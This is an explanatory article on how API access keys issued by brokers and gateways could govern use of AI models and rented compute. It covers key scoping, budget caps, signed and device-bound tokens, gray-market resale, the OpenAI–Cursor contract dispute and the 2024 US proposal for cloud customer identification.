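# Access keys issued by intermediaries as a way to govern the use of AI compute and frontier models

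## What a broker-issued access key is

An access key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it has permission to use a service. Companies that run large AI models use these keys to decide whose requests to answer, how many to answer and whom to bill, and companies that rent out data-centre capacity use them in much the same way. Often the key comes from a broker rather than from the company that runs the model. A broker is a business that has obtained access for itself and passes it on to its own customers, giving each a separate key. The broker can restrict each key, for example to one model or a fixed amount of use, and can set it to expire within minutes or hours.

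Broker-issued keys are of interest for policy because, if every use of a powerful model needed a valid key, the issuer could in principle also limit how much each customer uses, report that use, and turn away people who won't identify themselves. No law or licensing scheme appears to rely on broker-issued keys specifically. The parts exist separately in commercial software, US rules for cloud companies, and the restricted release of a few models, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how people get around them.

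### From provider to end user

The chain starts with the provider, which runs the model or owns the computing hardware ("compute"). Examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, and cloud companies. The broker gets its access from the provider. The broker's customer is typically a firm building a product, and the end user is the person who uses that product. Their programs communicate through APIs (application programming interfaces), each a published address and format for sending requests. The broker uses an upstream key for the provider's API, and the customer uses an access key for the broker's API. Providers usually charge per million tokens, a token being a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads or writes.

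A small firm might, for example, make software for translators. When a translator pastes in a paragraph, the program attaches the firm's access key and sends the request to the broker. The broker's gateway, the software that issues keys and counts usage, looks up the key and checks that it is still valid, that its scope covers the requested model and that the firm has not used up its cap. The gateway then replaces the access key with the broker's upstream key and forwards the text to the provider, which runs the model and returns the answer with a token count. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one account, uses the provider's token count to calculate the cost and deducts it from the customer's prepaid credits, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

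Real chains vary in who holds the key and who runs the model. *Who holds the keys?*, by the lawyer Webber, describes software developers who forward their business clients' prompts under the developers' own keys, so the clients never hold one. Amazon Bedrock, through which the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models, differs more because AWS runs the models itself. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS receives the model's software and copies it into accounts that the model's maker cannot access.

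### What each party can see

The broker usually knows the customer best. OpenRouter lists name, mailing address, email address and telephone number among the personal data it collects, though collecting a name doesn't verify it. The model provider learns much less. A customer may attach an identifier for each of its end users. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, OpenRouter includes this identifier in a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same person without revealing the original, and sends the provider only the hash. If the customer attaches no identifiers, the provider sees all its end users as one, and a block triggered by one of them can affect the whole account. Some intermediaries withhold identity deliberately. DuckDuckGo, the search company, promises users of its Duck.ai chat service that it passes no personally identifiable information to model providers.

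Customers also pay through the broker. OpenRouter accepts credit cards, AliPay and cryptocurrency from its customers, and its providers send their monthly invoices to OpenRouter. A provider in that position has no customer card number or billing address to check against other records.

Whoever runs the model has to read the prompt. A router forwards the text to the provider, and by default OpenRouter itself keeps only metadata such as token counts and response times, with exceptions for customers who opt in and for certain safety purposes. On Bedrock, the model's maker normally sees none of the text, but this depends on the contract, which can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would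 keep them for 30 days with human review. AWS's *Data retention* described the same sharing mode at the time, but the later version lists it as a legacy setting with no effect. As a condition set by the model's maker, AWS now keeps the text for up to 30 days and does any review itself, and it shares none of the text with the maker.

The provider can measure the total volume that passes through an upstream key, perhaps split by hashed identifier, but only the broker can tell which customer used how much. Both have less reliable information about location. The broker sees the network address a request comes from, which in the translators' case is the address of the software firm's server, wherever the translator is. The provider sees only the address of the broker's server.

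### Three things a key could enforce

A usage cap works only if all of a customer's use is counted. Counting within one account is easy, since the model produces an exact token count as it runs, but a single broker can't see what the customer uses elsewhere. A customer with a cap of one million tokens at each of five brokers therefore has a total cap of five million. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with rented compute, which is measured in arithmetic operations. The paper considers it feasible for a compute provider to estimate how many operations a large job used, but it also calls for standard, pooled reporting across providers, because a developer could otherwise split its training or deployment among several of them and stay under every threshold.

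A report to a provider or a regulator needs honest records. The provider can compare a broker's total with its own count for the upstream key, so the broker would find it hard to misreport the total. It could much more easily misstate how that total divides among customers, and it has a commercial reason to be lenient with the large ones. Honest records can still contain too little detail. A broker that stores timestamps, model names and token counts can report that a customer used forty million tokens last week, but not whether the customer used them for legal translation or for writing malware. AWS keeps fuller records for Bedrock. Under the rules in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for automated checks (some large customers have a temporary exemption), may have its staff review what the classifiers flag, can ask a customer to explain its use, and can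 suspend a customer that does not answer.

An identity check needs a true link between the key and a person, which is the condition that keys on their own meet least well. Most are bearer keys. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a "bearer token" as a credential that any party in possession can use without proving anything further. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the broker verifies who a customer is and who owns it, therefore establishes who received the key but not who later uses it.

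The link can also fail at the first step. AWS asks first-time users of Anthropic's models on Bedrock for a company name, a website, the intended users, an industry and use cases. According to documentation quoted in Classmethod's *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください* (a Japanese how-to page on sending that form), access follows as soon as the customer submits the details, which leaves no time for a person to check them first. Anthropic's own sign-up asks for more. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred entities more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions.

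Further down the chain, linking a request to a person depends on the customer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that customers send a stable hashed identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole organisation. It also asks customers to make sure that blocked people cannot "simply" open a new account, which suggests that OpenAI cannot prevent this itself. Cloudflare's *User Insights*, documentation for a commercial gateway, describes something stronger than a label chosen by the customer. When traffic passes through a login system, each request carries a verified identity, while the gateway groups traffic with no identity attached under one anonymous identifier. This is closer to what an identity rule would need, but it verifies only a login, and people can lend logins too.

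### Documented channels and undocumented relays

Some businesses forward requests without the model provider's knowledge. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of what it calls shadow APIs, offers the most usable distinction available between these and documented channels. A documented channel discloses how requests reach the model, is run by a verifiable corporation that has terms of service and issues corporate invoices, and serves only the regions that the provider allows. A shadow API does not disclose the route, is typically run by an individual who takes payment personally, and is sold in regions that the provider has closed. Cloud marketplaces such as Bedrock and disclosed routers such as OpenRouter are documented channels.

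The list by Zhang and colleagues associates documented channels with customers who bring their own upstream key, and shadow APIs with keys or credits that the intermediary issues. But brokers also issue their own keys, and OpenRouter sells prepaid credits, with the customer's own provider key as an option. Zhang and colleagues therefore call a service a shadow API only if it both sells access on its own credentials and leaves its upstream route undocumented. For a system of broker-issued keys, the source of the credentials matters less than whether the provider knows about the broker and whether a regulator could find a legal person to hold responsible. A relay that fails on both counts can still issue, meter and cut off keys, but it enforces only its own rules.

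Being documented does not make a channel transparent about its customers, as Duck.ai shows. It means that there is someone to ask.

### How a key reaches the wrong person

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade with many specialised parts, including firms that acquire accounts in bulk, dealers in unused quota, makers of false credentials, subscriptions split among several people, and accounts paid for with stolen cards. For anyone designing a key, these fall into four cases according to who is cooperating with whom, although writers on the subject tend to group them all as "abuse".

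When a key is stolen, the customer is a victim and wants the key revoked as soon as it notices the theft. A short expiry time therefore helps, as does tying the key to a particular machine or to a secret that the thief did not copy, and a low cap limits the customer's bill.

When a customer willingly shares a key with a colleague or friend, expiry does little more than inconvenience them, because the customer will share the next key too. A usage cap still discourages sharing, because the customer gives away part of a fixed allowance. Requiring a login with each request also discourages it if the customer is unwilling to share the login.

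Someone who resells access is sharing it as a business, so they have a reason to collect as much of it as possible and keep it working, and they will put up with inconvenience if they are paid enough. Remedies have to target the business itself, through contract terms, the threat of losing every account, and monitoring for usage that looks like many people behind one key. They may also need to address the price gaps and regional bans that create the demand.

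When someone opens an account under a false or borrowed identity, the key itself is valid. The broker issued it, and the person who received it is the one using it, within its scope and cap. The error was in the identity check, and only a better check or a comparison across accounts will find it. Because each account has its own cap, a person with a hundred such accounts can use a hundred times as much as one account allows.

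These cases can overlap, since a thief may resell a stolen key, but a control that works against one can be close to useless against another. Recorded thefts, a resale market and accounts opened by the thousand all test these remedies.

### Why regulators look to intermediaries, and where the method stops

Governments already make private firms check their customers. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which verify passengers and refuse boarding, and to banks, which keep records and act against illicit flows of money. They propose that compute providers take on similar roles as securers of AI systems, record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers. Far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can take deposits, so a regulator would have few companies to oversee. Cloud access is also easier to adjust than hardware exports. A company that rents out a chip can meter its use by the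 hour and end the arrangement, but once an exporter has shipped the same chip, the buyer has it. Heim and colleagues rate revoking a customer's account "highly feasible" and note that compute providers do it routinely. They are less hopeful about identifying a particular model running on rented machines, which at present would mean looking at the customer's code or data.

Their argument covers raw compute and excludes services that offer ready-made models, though they add that the same capacities could help there. If anything, a model broker is better placed to use them, because the prompts pass through it and it knows which model it is serving.

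An intermediary has already withdrawn access to models on a large scale. According to InfoQ, on 12 June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock, citing a US export-control directive. Nobody could have recalled a sold chip that way. Anthropic depended on AWS to act, because it cannot enter the accounts where AWS runs its models. The measure was also blunt, since it cut off every customer, whether or not the directive was aimed at them.

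Model access keys can't restrict the use of a model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with their own suitable hardware can download and run it without a provider's approval or a key that could be revoked. Fortune (2026) noted in June that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, and put V4, from the Chinese open-model developer DeepSeek, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. If that comparison is right, keys to the closed American models were by then restricting access only to capability added since early spring. Users who rent machines to run an open model still need a key from the machines' owner, who can meter the hours and check the customer.

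## How gateways issue keys and enforce caps

A broker can enforce a key's limits at its own gateway or leave part of the enforcement to the provider. In the forwarding design, which the translators' software firm used in the example above, every request passes through the gateway, which checks it. OpenRouter works this way, as does LiteLLM, a gateway program that companies can run on their own servers. In the signed-token design, the broker writes the limits into a short-lived token and signs it. The customer sends the token directly to the provider, which checks the signature and applies the limits. This design exists mainly as a proposal, although some AWS keys come close to it.

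### Forwarding every request

The broker stores its upstream key in the gateway, where customers cannot read it. It then creates an access key for each customer and a record of what that key permits. In LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, the record can include the models the key may call, its owner, its expiry date, a budget in dollars, and limits on tokens and requests per minute. The key is only a random string that the gateway uses to find the record, so the broker can tighten a limit or block a key by editing its own database, without the customer's cooperation.

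The gateway then checks and forwards each request, as in the translators' example. It has to decide whether the request fits the budget before forwarding it, but the exact cost is known only after the model has finished. Spending can exceed the budget in that interval, as the calculation below shows.

Forwarding also lets the broker control what the provider learns about each customer. Customers can normally choose the end-user identifier sent to the provider, so a customer who has been blocked can change it to avoid being linked to the block. LiteLLM has a setting that overwrites this identifier with a hash of the access key. The provider then gets a stable label that the customer can't alter, and the broker can trace it back to one key. The setting is off by default, some providers drop the field, and the label identifies a key rather than a person.

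The main drawback is that the gateway holds valuable credentials and handles everyone's prompts. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes a web service for proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, which forwards requests using its users' own keys. The service's designers cite a breach at another service in October 2026 as a reason to hold these keys only in memory and delete them when the session expires, by default after 100 minutes. They concede that users still have to trust the service while it holds their keys. A broker cannot limit its exposure as much in this way, because it needs its upstream key for as long as it has customers.

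### Signing a token for direct use

*Dynaseal* (Zhao, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for phones, personal computers and small devices that call a model over the internet. A permanent key stored in each device is easy to steal, while a relay server adds delay and has to carry all the traffic. The scheme instead uses a JSON Web Token, a short set of signed statements in a standard format. Anyone can read the statements, but changing one makes the signature invalid.

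The broker first obtains a user ID and a secret from the provider. Each request then takes five steps:

1. The customer's device asks the broker for a token.
2. The broker writes a token containing its own user ID, the model name, the maximum number of tokens and an expiry time, signs it with the secret, and sends it to the device.
3. The device sends the token and the prompt directly to the provider.
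4. The provider checks the signature and the expiry time, runs the named model within the token limit, and returns the answer to the device.
5. The provider notifies the broker of the response, so that the broker can keep its own records.

Zhao and colleagues suggest an expiry time as short as one second, so that a copied token is almost immediately useless. One second is tight, because the token has to get from the broker to the device and then to the provider, and the broker's and provider's clocks have to agree. The paper describes no list of used tokens, and without one a device could send the same token several times even in that second.

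The token limit covers a single request. To enforce a monthly cap, the broker must add up the customer's past use and refuse to sign another token once the cap is reached. The provider is therefore responsible for scope, while the broker keeps the running total, which is only as accurate as the notifications in step five.

The reported results are limited to two comparisons. The first is a checklist of four features, including protection against tampering and control over the model and token limit. Dynaseal has all four, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI's interface has two, and OpenAI's, as of December 2024, has none. The second covers traffic at the broker's server, which Zhao and colleagues give as "2x" for a relay and "minimal" for Dynaseal, with no measured volumes or delays. "Minimal" is also hard to reconcile with a notification that they say contains the content of the response, since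 a broker that received every answer in full would lose part of the saving. The paper makes a reasonable case that the design is coherent, but it doesn't test it under load or attack.

Under this design, the provider receives requests from the customer's own network address instead of the broker's, which helps if it wants to apply regional restrictions. The broker no longer handles the prompts, so it can't screen them. Because the provider knows the secret, it could have produced any of the tokens itself, so a regulator couldn't settle a dispute between provider and broker from the signature alone. Signing tokens with a private key that only the broker holds would fix this.

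Amazon Bedrock's short-term keys are the closest commercial equivalent to Dynaseal tokens. According to AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock*, such a key is a pre-signed URL, a web address with a signature that AWS can verify. It carries the permissions of whoever generated it and lasts up to 12 hours. Unlike a Dynaseal token, it doesn't limit how many tokens a particular request can use.

### What current products can restrict

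Bedrock also has long-term keys, but AWS's *API keys* recommends them only for exploration. OpenRouter's *Management API Keys* describes a separate kind of key that brokers can use to create, limit, disable and delete customers' keys, but not to send requests to a model. The main controls compare as follows.

| Product | Key lifetime | What the key can reach | Spending limit on the key | How to cut it off |
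|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, short-term (AWS) | Up to 12 hours, or the rest of the login session if shorter | Whatever its creator may use, in one AWS region | Not among the key's settings | End the session, or deny its creator the use of such keys |
| Bedrock, long-term (AWS) | One day to no expiry | Permissions attached to the key's own user account | Not among the key's settings | Deactivate, reset or delete |
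| OpenRouter | Optional expiry date | Chosen models and model providers | Dollars, with optional daily, weekly or monthly reset | Disable or delete |
| LiteLLM | Any duration, or no expiry | Chosen models | Dollars, with optional resets | Block |

Each company offers keys that never expire. Expiry dates are also optional in OpenGateLLM, a gateway with documentation on a French government domain. A rule requiring short-lived keys would thus require a feature that brokers' software mostly has already, but that many brokers may not have turned on. The rule would also need to specify a maximum lifetime, since one AWS sample policy uses "short-lived" for keys that last up to 90 days.

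Short-lived keys don't have to inconvenience an honest customer. AWS supplies a small program that the customer's software calls before each request. The program returns the current key if it is still valid and otherwise generates a new one, so a service can run for months on keys that each last a few hours.

A key's scope can also exclude whole functions. According to AWS's *API keys reference*, Bedrock keys do not work for the operations that run Amazon's agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. AWS logs all calls to the service but omits the keys, so no one can obtain working keys from the log.

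A budget cap applies only to what the broker attached it to, such as a single key or a team. A limit on one key does little if the customer can create a second. For this reason, LiteLLM's paid edition offers a per-model budget that covers all of a user's keys. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, however, a personal budget does not apply to keys that belong to a team, where only the team's limits count. On OpenRouter, a spending cap by default does not count requests that customers make with their own provider key. These rules may be sensible for billing, but a regulator who wanted to cap a person's total use would have to write the rule so that it also covered additional keys, team keys and customers' own provider keys.

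Some settings fail without stopping traffic. LiteLLM reads past spending from a database, and if an operator sets a global budget without connecting a database, it logs a single warning and keeps serving requests past the limit. A broker can also have LiteLLM reject new keys that lack an expiry date, but if this check runs only when a key is created, a user can remove the date afterward. LiteLLM now offers one check that runs when a key is created, edited or replaced. An auditor would need to test what happens after an edit, because a list of newly issued keys would not reveal the problem.

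### The most a stolen key can cost

Suppose that a thief copies an access key and uses it as fast as the gateway allows. The thief has to stop when the budget runs out or the key expires, whichever comes first. So the most that the theft can cost is

**maximum loss = min(remaining budget, rate limit × remaining lifetime)**

with the rate limit in dollars per hour. Take a key with $500 left in its budget and a rate limit of $20 an hour. If it expires in one hour, the thief can spend at most $20. If it expires in 90 days, the rate limit alone would allow 2,160 hours × $20 = $43,200, but the budget stops the thief at $500, after 25 hours.

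When a key has more than those 25 hours left, the budget limits the loss, and shortening the key's lifetime from 90 days to 30 achieves nothing. With less time left, the key expires before the budget runs out, so a larger budget would not change the loss. A 12-hour key, the longest that Bedrock's short-term type allows, would limit the loss to $240 at the same rate.

A budget that resets gives much less protection. If the $500 is a monthly allowance, a 90-day key can run through parts of four calendar months and cost up to $2,000. With a weekly reset, it can touch 14 weeks and cost up to $7,000. With a daily reset, the budget doesn't stop a thief who spends $20 an hour, because that is only $480 a day, so the full $43,200 is at risk. LiteLLM lets a broker set several budgets on one key, such as $10 a day and $100 a month, so that the monthly budget limits how much the daily allowances can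 add up to.

Revoking a key shortens its remaining lifetime. If the customer notices the theft after five hours and the broker blocks the key immediately, the loss is at most $100, however long the key would otherwise have lasted.

The formula assumes that the limit is in dollars and that the thief took only the key. Gateways often limit requests or tokens per minute instead, so the broker has to convert that limit to dollars using the price of the most expensive model the key can call. Someone who controls the customer's machine can use the program that renews keys to continue the theft after the stolen key expires.

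Money is also a poor measure of some harms. If a key gives access to a model with dangerous capabilities, $20 of use might be enough to do serious damage. For such a model, the broker would have to base the cap on what a thief could do with the key, which is much harder to estimate than a bill.

### How simultaneous requests overshoot a budget

Budgets are often less exact than the formula implies. A gateway that records a request's cost only on completion will accept any request that arrives while the recorded total is below the limit, however much that request ends up costing. LiteLLM suggests a test in which a key has a daily budget of one ten-millionth of a dollar. The first request exceeds the budget but succeeds, and LiteLLM rejects the second.

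One request over budget rarely matters, but simultaneous requests multiply the error. Suppose a customer who has spent $499 of a $500 budget sends 100 requests at once, each costing $2. Because none has finished when the gateway checks them, it finds a total of $499 every time and admits all 100. When they finish, the customer has spent $699. In general, if *n* requests can be in progress at once and each costs at most *m* dollars, spending can exceed the budget by almost *n* × *m* dollars. LiteLLM offers a limit on parallel requests, which lowers *n* and so reduces the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it.

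Running several copies of a gateway adds another delay. Without a shared in-memory store, spending that one copy of LiteLLM records in a new per-model budget period may take up to about 20 seconds to register in another copy. A key spending $20 an hour would use about 11 cents in that time, but a key with no rate limit could spend much more.

The remedy is to reserve the maximum cost before forwarding anything, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. The gateway counts the tokens in the prompt, assumes that the answer will be as long as the request allows, and works out the price. It admits the request only if

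**money already spent + money on hold + maximum cost of this request ≤ budget**

and then adds that maximum to the money on hold. When the answer arrives, the gateway removes the hold and records the actual cost. Since no request can cost more than its hold, the total can't exceed the budget.

In the example, only $1 remains and each request could cost $2, so the gateway rejects all 100. With $20 left, it would admit ten and reject the rest. If those ten turned out to cost 50 cents each, it would record $5 and release the other $15 for later requests.

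This works only if the check and the hold happen in a single step that nothing can interrupt, using a total that every copy of the gateway shares. Otherwise the gateway could approve two requests against the same last $2. Each request also needs a maximum answer length, which the gateway can add if the customer leaves it out, and the maximum price has to include any extra charges, such as those for web searches the model runs. With an exact cap, the gateway rejects some requests that would have stayed within the limit. For ordinary billing, a broker may reasonably prefer to let spending go slightly over the cap.

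Signed tokens make the hold easier to calculate because the broker already states a token limit when it signs. The broker can place the hold then and release it when the provider reports the actual use. However, the hold is too small if the customer can use the same signed token twice.

### Keys that only one device can use

The alternative to a bearer key is to make the sender prove, with every request, that they also hold a secret that is never sent with the key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as DPoP or RFC 9449, is one internet standard for this.

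With DPoP, the customer's program generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key, ideally in a chip from which it can't be extracted, and gives the public key to the broker when requesting an access key. The broker ties the access key to a fingerprint of the public key. With each later request, the program sends a proof, signed with the private key, that contains the web address, the request type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access key. The receiving server verifies the signature, checks that the proof is recent and checks that the public key's fingerprint matches the one tied to the access key.

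With DPoP, someone who finds the access key in a log file or in published code cannot use it, because they cannot sign new proofs. This is a stronger defence than a one-second expiry, and it works for keys that last much longer. Zhao and colleagues describe no such binding for Dynaseal, though a broker could add one. DPoP does not help against an intruder who controls the customer's machine, because the intruder can use the private key to sign proofs without copying it.

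Binding a key to a device also doesn't stop a customer who chooses to share access. The customer can set up a server that accepts other people's prompts and forwards them under the customer's own key. Every check succeeds because the right device signs every proof. DPoP proofs do not cover the text of the prompt, but including it wouldn't help, because the customer would sign other people's prompts too. The broker can establish which device sent a request, but this kind of cryptography can't establish who wrote the prompt.

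Expiry doesn't stop this customer either, since the software fetches a new key whenever the old one expires. Access lasts until the broker closes the account. A cap on the whole account still limits total use, unless the customer obtains more accounts.

### What a provider can do about a broker

The broker controls the gateway, its records and the reports based on them, so a provider that doubts the broker cannot rely on the broker's software. The provider can limit or revoke the upstream key within moments, but a contract usually governs when it may do so.

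OpenAI's dispute over Cursor is a recent example. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, some of which OpenAI supplied under a custom contract with Cursor's maker. The company sold the models as part of a product instead of issuing keys, but like a broker, it stood between the provider and a large number of users. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the contract, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November.

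OpenAI said it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule, but it could act on a suspicion about the new owner because the contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of control. Without that clause, it might have had to wait for a violation and prove it.

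The contract also slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI gave the maximum notice under the contract, 76 days, and kept supplying the models that Cursor already had, but it withheld future models, including Astra, its most capable one. Withholding future models may be more useful than cutting off existing ones to a provider worried about new capabilities, since it takes effect with the next release and doesn't disrupt what customers have already built. The users had little legal protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

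Cursor users would still have had some access to OpenAI's models if the contract had ended. OpenAI told users in its help pages that they could enter their own OpenAI key in the editor, install OpenAI's coding extension, or connect through another gateway such as Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. These routes covered only some of Cursor's features, and they would have replaced one large account with many separate ones, some with OpenAI and some with other intermediaries. OpenAI can more easily identify and block a user who has a direct account, so ending the contract can improve oversight even when total use barely changes.

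OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The editor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

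OpenAI may have obtained the safeguards it wanted through its threat, or it may have been reluctant to lose a popular outlet for its models. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that the news site TechCrunch suggested OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, but notes that nothing confirms this. The announcement did not specify the new protections, so outsiders cannot tell how much control OpenAI gained over how Grok Build's customers use its models.

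## The 2024 US proposal to identify cloud customers

A provider that distrusts a broker can rely on its contract, as OpenAI did with Cursor, but the contract may not identify the broker's customers. A government can require every company in the chain to check its customers, as the US Commerce Department proposed for cloud computing in January 2024. The proposal covered rented machines rather than ready-made models, but it set out in detail how the law could require identity checks on customers who buy through a reseller.

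### From bank accounts to rented chips

The idea of identifying cloud customers came from banking. US banks must identify each customer and the people who own or control it, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. US export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips through a cloud service without any formal oversight. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they expected it to push customers towards other suppliers. If customers stay with a US cloud company, it can see how much computing power they use and can cut off their access.

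Their scheme would apply only to customers whose total number of arithmetic operations exceeded a threshold. They suggested starting at the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would have reached the threshold. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

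A customer above the threshold would have to give its registration details and the names of its directors and board members. It would also have to give the birth date, nationality, home address and government identification number of its key staff and each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The cloud company would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to.

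Cloud companies would report to the government only those customers that matched a high-risk profile, for example because they had strong links to a country of concern, could not explain their funding, or wanted far more computing power than the leading models of the day required.

Egan and Heim wanted Commerce to bar cloud companies from making unlicensed sales above the threshold to organisations on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. A customer with unclear funding might have to explain it or lose access. The cloud company would track each customer's running total of compute, issue warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached 100% without completing the identity check. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, since a customer who needs thousands of chips usually has to negotiate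 with a sales team in advance.

Banking also provided some warnings. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring.

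### What a cloud company already knows

The following year, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, proposed a wider role for cloud companies. As *securers*, these companies would protect developers' models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues think current defences can stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. As *record keepers*, the companies would store enough information about each customer's use for investigators to trace a harmful model to its developer.

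As a *verifier*, the cloud company would check developers' claims. If a developer said that it had trained several small models, which might be exempt from a reporting rule, the company would check whether the developer's usage looked more like one large model. As an *enforcer*, the company could withhold chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government of a large training run, or could slow or pause a suspicious job during an investigation.

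Most of this relies on records that cloud companies keep for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues assess how useful each type of record is and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, network addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly or not at all |
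| Power use, traffic between machines | What kind of job is running, and how large it is | Yes, but the job probably becomes less efficient |
| Activity inside each chip | How many operations the chips performed | Yes, but the job probably becomes less efficient |
| The customer's code and data | Which model is running, and on what data | Cloud companies do not normally look at these |

These records can distinguish large-scale training from inference, the running of a finished model, without anyone reading the customer's data. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks at a fairly constant rate. They exchange data in regular patterns, while little traffic enters or leaves the cluster. A cluster that serves a finished model receives users' prompts and sends back answers, so its workload rises and falls with demand.

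Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company ask a large customer what it intends to run, then use software to compare the answer with the machines' behaviour. Staff would investigate if the two didn't match or the software's result was inconclusive. The evidence that this would work is encouraging but indirect. In one experiment they cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But distinguishing model types is a different task from distinguishing training from inference, and the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud would have. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough, since it means 50 errors in every 1,000 jobs, and an error could lead to a false report to a regulator.

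The patterns also change as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so a training run can include a great deal of inference. A classifier built around the older pattern might mislabel such a run.

### From chip-hours to total operations

The size of a job is easier to estimate than its type. A cloud company can use the formula

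**total operations = chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second × utilisation**

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves.

Suppose a customer rents 38,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. The customer would be billed for about 82 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At 34% utilisation, the figure that Heim and colleagues assume, each chip performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Together the chips would perform about 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023 required developers to report a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that this would take around 60,000 chips over the same period. Their estimate appears too high, because at the peak speed and utilisation above, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

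If the cloud company does not know the utilisation, it can assume 100% to get an upper limit, here about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The limit doubles if the customer could have used 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast. The company can't prove from such a wide range that this customer crossed the threshold, but it can rule out small customers. A customer billed for one million chip-hours could not have come close under any of these assumptions.

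The total can also overstate the size of a model. Egan and Heim note that developers run many trials, so a whole project may use two to four times as many operations as the training run itself.

This method is harder to apply to a reseller. The cloud company might see 82 million chip-hours on the reseller's account, which could have gone to one very large model or to thousands of unrelated small jobs. Traffic between the machines would help the company tell which, but only the reseller would know whose jobs they were.

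### What Commerce proposed

The Commerce Department was acting on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting US servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. The order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed Commerce to also cover foreign resellers and require reports of large AI training runs. Both orders relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, which is why the identity checks did not extend to Americans.

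The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), applied to "infrastructure as a service", including free trials. This means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their own choice. The rule would have covered a company that rents out AI chips, but probably not a broker that sells only access to a ready-made model, because the broker's customers can send prompts but cannot choose what software to run.

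The proposal would have required each US cloud company to have a written customer identification programme. The company would have had to collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses, along with details of any beneficial owners. It would then have had to verify the foreign customers and foreign owners, with documents or by other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The programme would also have had to state when the company would refuse, monitor or close an account it could not verify. The company would have had to keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

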